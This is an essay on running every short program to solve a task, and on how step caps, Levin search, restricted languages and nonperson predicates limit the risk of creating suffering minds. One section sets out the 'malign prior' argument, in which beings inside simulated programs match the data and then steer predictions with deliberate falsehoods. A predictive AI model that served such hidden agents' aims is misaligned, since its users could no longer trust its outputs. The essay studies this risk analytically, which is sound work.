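The LessWrong thread *what could one do with truly unlimited computational power* is about an imaginary laptop that can run any program at any finite speed. One commenter proposes generating every program shorter than about 100 megabytes and returning the shortest, fastest one that passes a set of tests. They warn that some of these programs might be conscious, and ask whether anyone can be sure that 100 megabytes of code couldn't simulate a suffering human brain. They think running the programs from smallest to largest would limit the risk "somewhat", but that the risk would be hard to rule out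 entirely. They don't develop the idea, and it is unclear whether anyone had suggested this order for moral reasons before.

A hundred megabytes is 800 million bits, enough to hold the roundworm's wiring diagram more than 20,000 times over. No physical limit stops the imaginary laptop from reaching programs that long, so running the smallest programs first matters a great deal. If the shortest solution has 1,000 bits, the search skips every program between 1,000 and 800 million bits long. But it may still run about 2 × 10^301 programs before it finishes, and many of those could be complex.

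On a real computer, the computation required already limits an exhaustive search to programs shorter than about 100 bits. Starting with the smallest programs can therefore avoid running only those that are longer than the solution but still short enough for the machine to have reached. For a 20-bit solution on a machine that could reach 70 bits, this reduces the number of programs run from 2.4 × 10^21 to about two million.

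### How the search gets stuck

The simplest version of the procedure is this:

```
for length = 1, 2, 3, ...
    for each program of that length
        run the program until it stops
        if the output solves the task: return the program
```

It fails as soon as it meets a program that never stops, as program 100 in the toy language showed. In an ordinary language this happens almost at once. Lemus, Acuña and colleagues (2021), in *Computable Model Discovery and High-Level-Programming Approximations to Algorithmic Complexity*, searched through programs in IMP, a small Turing-complete language from a textbook. They measured a program's length by counting its parts, such as commands, variables and digits. By this measure, only four IMP programs have a length of three or less:

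- do nothing
- do nothing, then do nothing again
- while false is true, do nothing
- while true is true, do nothing.

The last of these runs forever, so a search with no time limit would never reach a fifth program.

### Giving every program the same number of steps

Lemus and colleagues capped the number of steps each program could run. They relied on a theoretical result that most programs that stop do so early. To set the cap, they took a random sample of 13,815,511 programs that stop and used the longest runtime in the sample. They accepted that this would cut off about one in a thousand of the programs that would eventually have stopped.

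With a cap in place, the search ran all 123,089,621 programs up to length 9. Programs of that length are still very simple. A loop that adds 1 to a variable while it is below 9 has length 12, so the search did not reach it.

A step cap that is too low defeats the purpose of size order. Suppose the shortest solution has 20 bits and needs 1,000 steps, but the designer allows only 500. The search abandons that solution halfway through and goes on to programs of 21 bits, 22 bits and so on until it finds a faster one. It may run a great many longer programs that it would never have reached with a higher cap. Kolmogorov's guarantee no longer holds either, because the result is only the shortest solution that finishes within the cap.

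A cap that is too high wastes time and lets every program run longer than necessary. Choosing a good cap requires some idea of how long the solution takes to run, which a user searching blindly usually lacks.

### Levin search

The computer scientist Leonid Levin published a method in 1973 that does without this knowledge. It divides computing time among all programs and halves a program's share for each extra bit of length. A physical computer can't run infinitely many programs side by side, so Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, give a version that proceeds in phases. With the programs in each phase sorted by length, it looks like this:

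```
for phase = 1, 2, 3, ...
    for each program of length up to phase, shortest first
        run the program for at most 2^(phase - length) steps
        if the output solves the task: return the program
```

Each phase doubles the time allotted to every program already in the search and adds programs one bit longer, which get a single step each. A program that never stops can't block the others, because the search moves on when that program's time runs out. Piepenbrock (2020) justifies favouring short programs on the grounds that they are more likely to be the true source of the data. This assumption underlies Solomonoff induction and is unrelated to suffering.

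The 20-bit solution needs 1,000 steps. In phase 29, a 20-bit program gets 2^9 = 512 steps, which is too few. In phase 30 it gets 1,024, and the search succeeds.

If the language is the kind Solomonoff induction uses, where the weights 2^(-length) add up to no more than 1, phase 30 takes at most 2^30 steps, or about 1.07 billion. The 29 earlier phases together take at most about the same number. The whole search therefore takes roughly 10^9 steps, and at most about 2.1 × 10^9.

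A designer who knew the right cap could give 1,024 steps to every program of up to 20 bits. This kind of language has at most 2^20 such programs, so that search also takes at most about 1.07 billion steps, but it distributes them very differently among programs. The table gives the longest that any single program can run before each search succeeds.

| Program length | Levin search | Same cap for all |
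|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 33,554,432 steps | 1,024 steps |
| 10 bits | 1,048,576 steps | 1,024 steps |
| 15 bits | 32,768 steps | 1,024 steps |
| 20 bits | 1,024 steps | 1,024 steps |
| 25 bits | 16 steps | not run |

Levin search gives a ten-bit program about a million steps, a thousand times as many as the solution needs. The commenter on *Computation Hazards* thought accidental suffering was most likely in small programs with very long runs, and expected practical approximations of Solomonoff induction to avoid them. But Levin search, one of the best-known attempts to make Solomonoff induction computable, gives the smallest programs the most time to run. If the commenter is right about where suffering is most likely, Levin search is the wrong way to limit the risk.

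It also runs programs longer than the solution, which strict size order never does. In this example, it has run programs of up to 29 bits by the end of phase 29. These runs are so short that they hardly matter. A 25-bit program gets 16 steps, too few to read all its own bits if it reads one per step.

Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a much steeper version, which halves a program's share of the steps for each place down the list, rather than for each bit of length as above. The first program gets half of all the steps, the next a quarter, and so on. A computer that performed 10^120 operations, Lloyd's figure for the whole observable universe, would run fewer than 400 programs this way, none longer than eight bits. If Altair was right about eight-bit programs, this would be as safe as any search could be, but it would find almost nothing.

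### Which repair is safer

Which of the two repairs works better depends on how well the designer can guess the solution's runtime. If no program can suffer in fewer than 100,000 steps, the example's cap of 1,024 steps prevents all suffering. Levin search, by contrast, gives at least 100,000 steps to every program of up to 13 bits, of which there can be at most 8,192.

Suppose the designer doesn't know the runtime and sets the cap at a million steps to be safe. Every program of up to 20 bits can then run long enough to suffer. That is up to 1,048,576 programs, 128 times as many as in Levin search. The search may also take a thousand times as long. So a cap set too high can be worse than Levin search, although a well-chosen one is better.

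A cautious designer might start with short programs and a low cap on steps, and allow longer programs or more steps only when the search fails. In the example, allowing 21-bit programs takes about as much computation as doubling the cap to 2,048 steps. Levin search does both in every phase. A designer who fears long runs more than complicated programs would rather add the bit, and one with the opposite worry would rather double the cap. The busy beaver results don't settle which option is safer, because they show that small programs can run for an immense time but not that anything in those runs resembles a mind.

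A designer could also combine the methods by running Levin search with a ceiling on the runtime of any one program. With a ceiling of 10,000 steps, the search in the example would still succeed in phase 30, but no ten-bit program would run for a million steps. If the solution needed 20,000 steps, the search would miss it, and the designer would have to raise the ceiling and start again.

### Adding up the expected harm

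These comparisons are special cases of one sum:

expected harm = the sum, over all lengths, of
(number of programs run) × (chance that one contains a sufferer within its allotted steps) × (average harm if it does)

Nobody can fill in the chance or the harm, but the sum makes it clear what each safeguard changes.

| Safeguard | Number of programs run | Chance of a sufferer | Harm if there is one |
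|---|---|---|---|
| Size order | falls to zero above the solution's length | unchanged | unchanged |
| Step cap | rises if the cap cuts off the solution | falls | falls, because the experience is shorter |
| Memory cap | rises if the solution needs more memory | falls | largely unchanged |

Running the smallest programs first reduces risk most when the longest programs account for most of the expected harm. If each extra bit roughly doubles the number of programs, about half of all the programs have the maximum length. If these are at least as likely to suffer as shorter ones, and suffer as badly, they account for at least about half of the expected harm, which stopping one bit earlier would avoid. If the chance of suffering fell by more than half with each extra bit, most of the harm would come from the shortest programs, and running them first would prevent little of it. There is no obvious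 reason to expect such a steep fall when every program is allowed the same number of steps.

In Levin search, each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs but halves the steps each one gets, so the search spends about the same total time on every length. Suppose harm depends only on how many steps a computer spends on programs of a given kind, and 10-bit and 20-bit programs are equally prone to suffering. The search then does about as much harm at 10 bits as at 20, and stopping at 20 bits instead of 21 makes little difference.

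Levin search in phases also restarts each program in every phase, so a program that reached a painful state in phase 27 would go through the same state again in phases 28, 29 and 30. A computer could avoid this by saving each program's memory at the end of a phase and continuing from there, though doing this for a billion programs would take a lot of storage.

### What a memory cap adds

A step cap already limits memory somewhat, because a program can write on at most one new square of tape per step. A separate memory cap matters more in Levin search, where a ten-bit program could run for a million steps, write on as many as a million squares, and build something far larger than its own code.

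With a cap of 1,000 bits, no program could store the 36,000-bit code for the roundworm's wiring. But some things that might suffer would still fit easily, including most of the tiny networks that Herzog and colleagues describe and the ten-line program with its two signals. A program might also simulate a larger network than it could store by working out each connection from a rule when needed, provided it could still keep track of what each neuron was doing.

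A memory cap doesn't limit runtime in practice either. A program confined to 1,000 bits must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, but it can pass through up to 2^1000 different states first. Once it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat forever, so the computer can abandon it without losing a solution. If the repeated states were painful, this check would end the pain long before a generous step cap did. The check doesn't help with programs that keep reaching new states, and those seem more likely to develop anything like a mind.

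### A short program in one language may be a large one in another

Running programs in size order relies on short programs being simple. But a program that is simple in one language might not be simple in another, as Obermeyer points out in *Mapping the Space of Programs, Searching the Space of Languages*. He shows how to find a language in which the most useful functions on a given list have the simplest programs. Size order would be much safer in a language where the functions most likely to produce suffering had the longest programs. However, we would need to know which functions those are before we could design such a language.

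The length of a program's shortest version can differ between two Turing-complete languages by at most the length of a translator, but a translator can easily be hundreds of bits long. This limit therefore puts almost no constraint on the order in which programs under 100 bits are run. A program that takes 20 bits in one language could take 400 in another.

People who use Levin search in practice choose languages with powerful instructions, because the plain version is too slow. Schaul and Schmidhuber calculate that a 50-bit solution makes the search about 10^15 times slower than running the solution directly. To reduce this slowdown, they give short codes to instructions that suit the task. In their test on 100 logic puzzles, each with 250 yes-or-no variables, the code 11 ran one complete puzzle-solving program. The codes 01, 001, 0001 and so on ran another, each with different random choices.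 Their search was never more than three times slower than the better of these two solvers.

Every candidate in that search is a substantial piece of software, though its code is only a few bits long. The candidates are safe to run because people wrote both solvers and know what they do, not because their codes are short. If one of the instructions had simulated a neural network of any chosen size, a few more bits could have specified a network with as many neurons as a fly's brain.

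A program's length can become misleading even if the language starts out simple. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver works on a series of tasks and stores each solution, which later programs can call or copy and edit. He first trained it on a simple pattern of symbols, which took about a third of a day on a personal computer. Within a few more days it had learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, for any number of discs. The shortest solution for 30 discs has more than a billion moves.

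A few new instructions can call a great deal of code from earlier tasks, so after many tasks the shortest candidates might be among the most complicated. A designer who ran programs in order of size for moral reasons would have to count the length of everything a program calls, which would give up much of the speed that makes the method attractive.

### Tasks that have no first success

A search that runs programs from smallest to largest has to stop at some point, so the user must be able to check a proposed solution. This is easy if the task is to find the factors of a large number, because the computer only has to multiply them together. Levin search was designed for problems whose solutions are easy to check.

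Solomonoff induction has no stopping point, because it needs every program that fits the data. A version that a computer can run must stop at a length or time limit that the designer chose in advance, but it still runs every program within that limit, even if it starts with the smallest.

A designer could change the task to finding only the shortest program that reproduces the data. With 010101 as the data, the search would stop at the ten-bit program that prints 01 over and over, without running the 14-bit program that fits equally well so far. But the predictor would then be certain that the next bit is 0, whereas the two programs together gave that a probability of about 94%. If the next bit were 1, the search would have to resume where it stopped. Each wrong prediction leads the search to run longer programs, so the safeguard weakens as the predictor learns about a complicated world.

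The same difficulty arises whenever the user wants the best program rather than one that is good enough. The goal in the LessWrong reply is to find the shortest and fastest program. If speed only breaks ties between programs of equal length, the search can stop once it has tried every program of the same length as the first solution. If a large gain in speed could make up for a few extra bits, the search has to try longer programs too. To keep the benefit of size order, the user has to set a score in advance and accept the first program that reaches it.

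### Harder tasks

Even when the goal is clear, the solution might be long. Lemus and colleagues counted 123 million IMP programs up to length 9 and 361 billion up to length 12. Each additional unit of length multiplies the number by about 14, so a slightly harder task can require running thousands of times as many candidates.

In Levin search, a harder task also means longer runs for the short programs. Suppose the solution is 60 bits long and still needs only 1,000 steps. The search finds it in phase 70, after at most 2.4 × 10^21 steps, which would take about 39 minutes on a computer performing 10^18 steps a second. By then each ten-bit program has had more than 10^18 steps, and each 40-bit program about a billion. If every program were instead capped at 1,024 steps, a longer solution would not give the short programs any more time.

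Running the smallest programs first therefore protects least on the hardest tasks, which give people the strongest reason to use an unlimited computer. On real hardware, exhaustive search couldn't solve those tasks anyway, and Schmidhuber remarks that slowdown factors beyond 2^500 don't make sense within this universe.

### When the shortest solution contains minds

Size order also assumes that the first program to succeed will be harmless. An argument about Solomonoff induction gives a reason for doubt. Some AI safety researchers believe that its preference for short programs is "malign", in the sense that it could give control of the predictions to beings inside the programs. The argument has four steps:

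1. Simple laws of physics take few bits to write down, so some short programs compute whole universes.
2. Intelligent beings may evolve in some of those universes.
3. These beings might realise that someone elsewhere could be making predictions by running every program, and that some part of their own universe would serve as a program's output.
4. They could arrange that part to match the data, so that their program survives, and then change it when a false prediction would benefit them.

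Their program has to specify the laws of their universe and where to read the output. If this takes fewer bits than describing the real source of the data, their program gets more weight than the one that describes the real source.

The third and fourth steps are speculative. The beings would have to guess what data the user has and where the user will look, and it isn't obvious that they would care about a universe they can't visit. But a short program that reproduces the data by computing an inhabited universe could create suffering even if the inhabitants never tried to influence anyone. In the search that Cannell imagined in *Dreams of AIXI*, the shortest program that reproduces everything humanity has observed may well compute such a universe. For that data, a search that runs the smallest programs first could reach a program full of minds before a longer one without any.

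Limits on runtime protect against this much better than size order does. Our universe has needed up to 10^120 operations so far. Even if a single Levin search used all of those operations, a 200-bit program would get only about 4 × 10^59 steps. A smaller or simpler universe might produce life sooner, though nobody knows how much sooner. The danger is therefore serious for the ideal method and for the imaginary laptop, but very remote for a search on a real computer.

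A mind could also be part of the shortest solution to an ordinary task with a clear goal, as in Kaye's example of a program consisting of a mind and an English description of the problem. A step cap would not help here either, because any cap that gives the program time to find the answer also gives the mind time to work on it, whatever condition the program has put that mind in. The search would then report success, and the user, having checked only the answer, might run the program many more times.

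## Searching in a language that is not Turing-complete

Instead of imposing a step cap on programs, a designer could restrict the language they are written in, choosing one that cannot express every computation in the hope that it cannot express a mind either. Whether this works depends on which computations the language leaves out.

### Four kinds of restricted language

A finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and has no tape to write on. Its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. Two states are enough to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, because the automaton can switch states at each 1. But no finite automaton can tell, for strings of every length, whether a string contains as many 0s as 1s, because the difference between the two counts can exceed any fixed number of states.

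A fixed-depth circuit sends signals through a set number of layers of gates, and each gate works once. For example, a two-layer circuit can check whether at least two of three switches are on. Three gates in the first layer each check whether a different pair of switches is on, and a gate in the second layer checks whether any pair is. Some simple tasks need very large circuits. A two-layer circuit of this kind needs more than half a million gates to check whether 20 inputs contain an odd number of 1s, although the two-state automaton can do this for a string of any length.

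Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie described a stronger language, LOOP, in 1967. Its variables hold whole numbers. A program can set a variable to zero, add one to it, copy it to another variable, or repeat a block of instructions the number of times given by a variable. The computer fixes the number of repetitions when it enters the loop, and nothing inside the loop can change that number. Meyer and Ritchie proved that LOOP programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions, which include addition, powers, finding the nth prime and most of the other functions that number theorists study.

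LOOP is a total language, meaning that every program in it is guaranteed to stop. Other total languages can express more, including the language inside Coq (now called Rocq), the proof checker that the busy beaver collaboration used. Coq's language can express the Ackermann function, which always stops but grows too fast for any LOOP program to compute. It lets a function call itself as long as each call works on something smaller. Coq accepts a function that adds up a list by removing the first number and calling itself on the rest, because the list gets shorter each time. It rejects a function that repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1, because nobody has proved that this process always ends.

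No total language can express every program that stops. Suppose we number all of such a language's programs that turn one whole number into another. A new program reads a number n, runs program n on the input n, and adds one to the result. It always stops, because program n does. But it differs from program 1 on the input 1, from program 2 on the input 2, and so on, so it is not on the list. A total language therefore can't express an interpreter for all its own programs, and anyone running an open-ended search through them has to write it in a stronger language.

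### Leaving out programs that never stop

In a short post on an internet forum, one writer argued on practical grounds that a search for programs can leave out those that never stop without losing anything useful. The post did not mention suffering. The writer said that in practice, all useful algorithms stop. A programmer facing a question that might take forever will either set a cutoff or write a function that does a limited amount of work, along with a controller that decides whether to call it again. Neither change makes a program much longer, so a search that excludes an endless program should find a version of similar length that stops.

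For example, the 25-state machine that looks for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture may never stop. A version with a cutoff could check the first million even numbers and then answer "don't know". Coq programmers often add such a cutoff by giving a function a number, called fuel, that falls by one with each call, and the function stops when the fuel runs out. The writer acknowledged that "don't know" is a new kind of answer, but thought that avoiding endless programs more than made up for it.

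This is convincing as a claim about useful programs, but the version with a controller does not fully protect against suffering. If the limited function advances a simulated brain by one millisecond and saves the result, the controller can keep calling the function forever, so the controller needs a limit too.

The writer was partly responding to AABoyles, in *AABoyles's Shortform*, a series of brief posts on LessWrong. AABoyles asked which algorithms people could never discover within the lifetime of the observable universe, except by accident. AABoyles estimated that a search that generates every string of bits could reach programs of about 265 bits, allowing one program for each atom in the observable universe. A search can go further by erasing each program before writing the next, and the 400-bit limit from Lloyd's figures allows for this.

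AABoyles also noted that some programs do nothing useful for a long time and then start to produce something. Since we can't know whether they will stop, we might not run them for long enough. A total language solves only part of this problem, because it guarantees that a program will stop but not that it will stop soon.

### Eight nines of computing time would not be enough

A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second could run the following program for 99,999,999 years and barely have started, even though the program is certain to stop:

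```
x = 1
repeat 5 times:
    y = 1
    repeat x times:
        repeat y times:
            y = y + 1
    x = y
```

The innermost loop doubles y. If y is 4 when the loop begins, the computer adds 1 to y four times and y becomes 8. The middle loop repeats the doubling x times, so y ends up as 2^x. The outer loop then copies that number into x and starts again.

| Pass | x before | x after | Additions in this pass |
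|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 65,535 |
| 5 | 65,536 | 2^65536 | about 2 × 10^19,728 |

The first four passes take less than a trillionth of a second. The fifth needs far more operations than Lloyd's limit of 10^120 for the whole observable universe. The program takes 76 bits in LOOP, with three bits for each kind of instruction and two for each variable. An exhaustive search could reach a program that long, and without a step cap it would get stuck there, as the search in the toy language got stuck on program 100.

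A total language rules out a universal dovetailer that runs forever. But LOOP can imitate any Turing machine for a number of steps computed in advance, because each step requires only a table lookup and simple arithmetic. A LOOP program could therefore compute 2^65536 and then run a dovetailer for that many steps, which is long enough to start every program of up to 32,767 bits in a Turing-complete language. With a sixth pass of the outer loop, the dovetailer would start programs far longer than the 10^15 bits that Cannell estimated for the connections of a human brain.

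*An Unsimulated Simulation*, a LessWrong post, includes a few lines of Python that work in a similar way. They run every program in a minimal language for a googolplex of steps, or 10^(10^100). No physical computer could count that far, because the counter would need about 3 × 10^100 bits and Lloyd estimates that the observable universe can hold 10^90. On the imaginary laptop with unlimited speed, each run would finish, but the code as a whole would never stop because the list of programs is endless. The code therefore could not be written in a total language, but a version that covered only programs up to some fixed length could be. On that laptop, a ban on endless programs would therefore prevent very little.

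A mind does not need an endless program either, because simulating a brain for a fixed time is a finite computation. At one step per millisecond, an hour takes 3.6 million steps, so one loop can count the steps while another goes through the neurons. Writing the number of steps takes 22 bits for an hour and 42 bits for a life of eighty years. If running such a simulation is enough to produce suffering, a LOOP program can produce a lifetime of it. The language excludes only suffering that never ends, which any step cap also prevents.

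### Whether a weaker language would help

If computation is enough to produce a mind, even the weakest languages can express one in principle. Every physical computer has limited memory, so it is a finite automaton with an enormous number of states. Restricting the language mainly makes the program longer. An automaton that lists its states one by one may need 2^1000 entries to match a simulation with 1,000 bits of memory.

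Forbidding nested loops has a similar effect in LOOP. A single loop can multiply a number by two or three, but without nesting, a program needs more bits for each further multiplication. In the encoding above, every 76-bit program without nested loops stops in well under a thousand steps. Circuits are even more restricted, because each gate works only once. A circuit that takes 100 bits to describe can't perform more than 100 operations.

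Running the smallest programs first is safer in a language without loops. In a Turing-complete language, and even in LOOP, a short program can perform a vast amount of computation. Without loops, a program has to be long to compute that much, so a size-ordered search reaches it late or never. This helps if any accidental suffering would come from small programs that run for a very long time.

Restricting the language makes solutions longer too. A program with loops can solve the Towers of Hanoi in a few lines, but one that could only list moves would need more than a billion of them for 30 discs. A search restricted to such programs would be fairly safe, but nearly useless for any task that requires repetition.

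### Whether a system without feedback could suffer

According to some theories, a circuit without feedback can't suffer, however large it is. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious, and that experience begins when later areas send signals back. Integrated information theory also implies that no system without feedback is conscious, though it would apply to the processor running the search, not the circuit it simulates.

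Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Unfolding Argument* that theories of this kind are either false or beyond the reach of science. They start from the fact that a network without feedback can imitate one with feedback. For example, a neuron can switch on at its first signal and then stay on by sending its output back to itself. Three neurons in a row can do the same for three moments. The first receives the first moment's signal and passes its result to the second, which also receives the second moment's signal. The third receives the second neuron's result and the third moment's signal, and it ends up on exactly when the original neuron would be.

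The argument has four premises:

1. Scientists study consciousness through what people report, or through measures that they know to track those reports.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a network without feedback that gives the same responses to the same inputs.
3. No experiment can tell the two apart unless it measures what happens inside them.
4. Measurements of the inside can't settle which one is conscious, because how the inside produces consciousness is what scientists are trying to find out.

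If a theory says that consciousness requires feedback, it implies that the second network is not conscious, which no experiment can check. Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces the parts of a patient's brain that process sound with an implant that has no feedback but sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient would still say that she enjoys the sound of rain, and the only reason to think she no longer consciously hears it would be a prior belief in the theory.

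Engineers have trained networks with and without feedback to play Atari games better than people do, but the version without feedback usually needs many more neurons. We can unfold a network by making a fresh copy of it for every step, as with the three neurons in a row. A fruit fly's brain has 139,000 neurons, so unfolding an hour of its activity in millisecond steps takes about 500 billion neurons. Doerig and colleagues suggest that brains use feedback because they have to fit inside a skull.

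*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) agrees that the problem is serious, because the physical process that such a theory identifies with consciousness need not go with any particular behaviour. Others have resisted the argument. Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun published a reply in 2019, listed in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020), whose title calls for a science "beyond functionalism/behaviorism". An abstract on World Wide, a site that lists scientific talks, gives two objections:

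- Two networks can respond alike without having the same experiences. The speaker builds on the philosopher Ned Block's example of a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, which few people would credit with a mind.
- The two networks may match only in how they turn a fixed input into an output, and not in how their activity unfolds over time.

The first objection is stronger here. It shows that identical behaviour doesn't prove that the network without feedback is conscious. But the unfolding argument requires only that experiments can't determine which network is conscious, and the lookup table is a case where behaviour is little evidence of consciousness. The second objection matters less for a search with a step cap, because a copy only has to match the original for a limited number of steps.

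Defenders of integrated information theory can also appeal to their own experience, as Albantakis does. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig had already argued, in a paper she cites, that first-person experience can't rescue such theories. The debate has continued, and *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) cites the original argument, two replies and their rejoinder.

Someone who bans feedback from a search is therefore relying on a theory that behaviour can't confirm. Many rival theories don't rule out consciousness without feedback. Global workspace theory, for instance, need not require feedback, since Doerig and colleagues sketch a network that shares its message by copying it from each layer to the next. If that theory is right, a large enough circuit without feedback could be conscious. The ban would still keep short programs from doing much computation, whichever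 theory of consciousness is right.

### Languages that turned out to be Turing-complete

A restricted language protects a search only if it is as weak as its designer thinks. The writer Gwern keeps a catalogue, *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, of systems that turned out to be able to express any computation although they seemed to have little to do with programming. The list includes:

- **mov**, an instruction that copies data between a computer's processor and its memory. Programmers have used this instruction alone to run the video game *Doom*.
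- **Page faults**, which occur when a program asks for memory that isn't available. A carefully arranged series of them can carry out any computation without the program executing a single instruction.
- **CSS**, the language that sets the colours and layout of web pages. It can run Rule 110 if someone keeps clicking the mouse to move to the next row. By February 2026 the Chrome browser apparently no longer needed the clicks, and someone had built a working processor in CSS.
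- **PowerPoint animations**, which can act as a Turing machine if the user keeps clicking on the only animation available.
- ***Magic: The Gathering***, a card game whose rules can force the players to carry out a computation.

A small addition can make a system Turing-complete. Statements about whole numbers can't describe every computation if they use only addition, but they can if they also use multiplication. Gwern treats any feature that replaces one piece of text with another, or changes a cell according to its neighbours, as a warning sign. The catalogue also quotes the computer scientist Christopher Langton, who warned that simple machines moving around a grid may be Turing machines if they come across their own earlier marks. If they never do, they are only finite automata.

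Gwern's main concern is security, since an attacker can use a hidden computer to take over the system around it. He concludes that designers have to make systems secure from the start, which is one reason computer scientists develop languages that are provably not Turing-complete. A blind search has no attacker, but it tries every input up to some length, so it could run one of these constructions without anyone noticing. Most of them are too long for a search to reach. One of the shortest in the catalogue is a 50-byte JPEG XL image that implements Rule 110. That is 400 bits, about the longest input a search could reach with the whole observable universe as its computer. Even that image can't compute much, because the format appears to divide pictures into squares of at most 1,024 pixels a side, and the pattern can't grow beyond them.

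## Checking a program before running it

Restricting the language rules out whole classes of programs in advance. A designer could instead keep a Turing-complete language, test each program, and run only the ones that pass. Yudkowsky described in 2008 what such a test would have to do.

### A test that can answer "don't know"

A nonperson predicate is a test that reads a program and gives one of two answers, "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It can answer "don't know" about any number of harmless programs, but it must never answer "definitely not a person" about a program that is a person. A designer can use several such tests and run a program if any one of them clears it, but a flaw in one test would then make the whole set unsafe.

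The test doesn't require a full theory of consciousness. Arbital's *Nonperson predicate* explains that we only need to be sure what isn't a person, not what is. Similarly, a mushroom picker who can recognise one edible kind and leaves everything else alone doesn't need to know which of the others are poisonous.

Some programs should pass the test easily. *Computation Hazards* gives the examples of squaring the numbers from 1 to 100 and of any process with a short repeating cycle. A Turing machine that repeats the same 50 steps visits at most 50 squares of tape per cycle. The test must also confirm that the cycle starts early, because a program can run for an immense time before it begins to repeat, as Skelet #1 does.

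The hard part is making the test useful. A test that cleared only rocks would be perfectly safe, as Arbital points out, but nobody could build anything with it. An AI that has to predict people needs the test to clear some fairly detailed models of people. A blind search needs it to clear only one program that solves the task.

For a search, however, the test should clear only programs that can't suffer. A test for persons could correctly clear a program that suffers without being a person. Under the stricter standard, it is debatable whether even a program that repeats a short cycle should be cleared. Some of the tiny networks that Herzog and colleagues describe do little more than pass signals around a loop. A mathematical proof can show that a program repeats the same 50 steps forever, but it can't show that 50 steps are too few for suffering.

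### What Rice's theorem rules out

A theorem that H. G. Rice published in 1953 concerns properties of a program's input-output behaviour, meaning what the program produces for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell correctly, for every program, whether the program has it. This seems at first to make any such check of a program before running it impossible.

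For example, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever prints 15. To find out whether program A stops, we could write program B, which runs A with its printing turned off and then prints 15. B prints 15 if and only if A stops, so checking B would show whether A stops. No algorithm can determine this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

But the theorem applies only to tests that correctly classify every program. A cautious test could certify that a program never prints 15 if its text contains no print instruction, and return "unknown" for all others. It would never be wrong, but it would fail to certify many programs that contain a print instruction and never reach it. Similarly, Coq accepts only functions that it can verify will stop.

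The theorem may not apply to consciousness, because consciousness may not be a property of behaviour. Hertel (2024), in *On The Computability of Detecting Machine Consciousness*, compares two programs that accept every input. One accepts immediately, while the other first runs a conscious routine. They behave identically, but only the second is ever conscious. Nautilus' *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem* describes a more familiar worry, that a machine could fake the behaviour of a conscious being and feel nothing.

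Consciousness falls outside Rice's theorem, which covers only properties of a program's input-output behaviour, but it could still be hard to detect. Some properties outside the theorem are easy to check, such as whether a program takes more than 1,000 steps, which anyone can find out by running it. But no algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever reaches a particular instruction, and that property is outside the theorem too.

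### Hertel's proof about detectors

Hertel's main result is that an infallible detector of machine consciousness, if one can exist at all, must itself be capable of consciousness. It relies on three assumptions:

- The right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware.
- Consciousness is either present or absent, and ordinary software lacks it.
- A simulation of a conscious computation is itself conscious.

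The proof resembles Turing's. Suppose a detector is always right and never conscious. We build a program D that takes the text of any program and uses the detector to check whether that program would be conscious when given its own text. If the detector outputs yes, D stops. If it outputs no, D runs a short routine that is conscious. Now we give D its own text. If the detector outputs yes, D stops without having been conscious. If it outputs no, D runs the routine and becomes conscious. The detector is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

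A conscious detector avoids the contradiction, because its presence inside D would make the answer "yes" true. Hertel suspects that a conscious detector is impossible too, but has not proved it. Even if one were possible, we would need to confirm that it was conscious, which might require another detector. Using one to screen programs in a search could also create a conscious being for every program it checked.

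If a search runs each program for at most n steps, a detector only has to check whether the program becomes conscious within those steps. Hertel argues that such a detector is possible if a computer can simulate the physics of consciousness and report when the relevant laws take effect. This assumes most of what needs to be shown, as Hertel largely concedes. The detector would also work by simulating the program, so it would be conscious whenever the program was. Hertel proves that, for large enough n, an unconscious detector that finishes in slightly fewer than n steps can't always be right.

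In the 2024 version, Hertel claims too broadly that the main proof works for virtually any property that some programs have and others lack. One counterexample is the property of having a text with an even number of characters, which a checker whose own text has an odd number of characters can detect. In a 2025 revision with the same title, Hertel limits the claim to properties that simple programs lack and that carry over to simulations. Hertel still assumes that consciousness is all or nothing, so the proof does not cover Tomasik's graded view.

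More importantly for a search, the result does not rule out a nonperson predicate. Suppose D instead runs a cautious test, then runs the conscious routine if the test clears the program and stops if it returns "don't know". When we give D its own text, a sound test returns "don't know". D then stops, so the test has made no mistake. The proof shows only that the test must fail to clear at least one harmless program.

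Hertel also defines the fewest steps in which any program can become conscious. On Hertel's assumptions, a step cap below that number would prevent every program from becoming conscious, without any other test. Hertel wonders whether running a program that reaches this minimum would take a future supercomputer or just an early smartphone.

### When checking means running

Running a program is the most direct way to find out what it does, but doing so could create the being that the test was meant to prevent. *Computation Hazards* warns that a test might simulate a person by running parts of the program, or by building a model of a person to compare it with. Butnaru likewise comments that the test itself must not commit mind crime. So we seem to need a second test to check the first, and a third to check the second.

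The regress stops if people can see that the first test is harmless. A stored program does nothing, so a test that only reads its text creates no mind, unless the test's own calculations are conscious. A test that counts instructions or looks for loops is ordinary software that a person can read in full. Running a program for a few steps is also acceptable if those steps are too few to cause suffering.

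The regress is harder to avoid when the test has to predict a long run. Contributors to the busy beaver project found a shortcut for Skelet #1, but shortcuts exist only where the run is simpler than it looks. If a program built something like a mind, the only way to predict its behaviour might be to go through much the same steps. The test would then have to return "don't know" for the programs that most need checking.

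### Adding the test to a size-ordered search

In a search that runs the smallest programs first, the test comes just before each run:

```
for each program, shortest first
    if any test on the list clears it:
        run it up to the step cap
        if the output solves the task: return the program
    otherwise: skip it
```

The list might include the following tests. The 50-step limit is only an example, and it assumes that nothing can suffer in so short a run.

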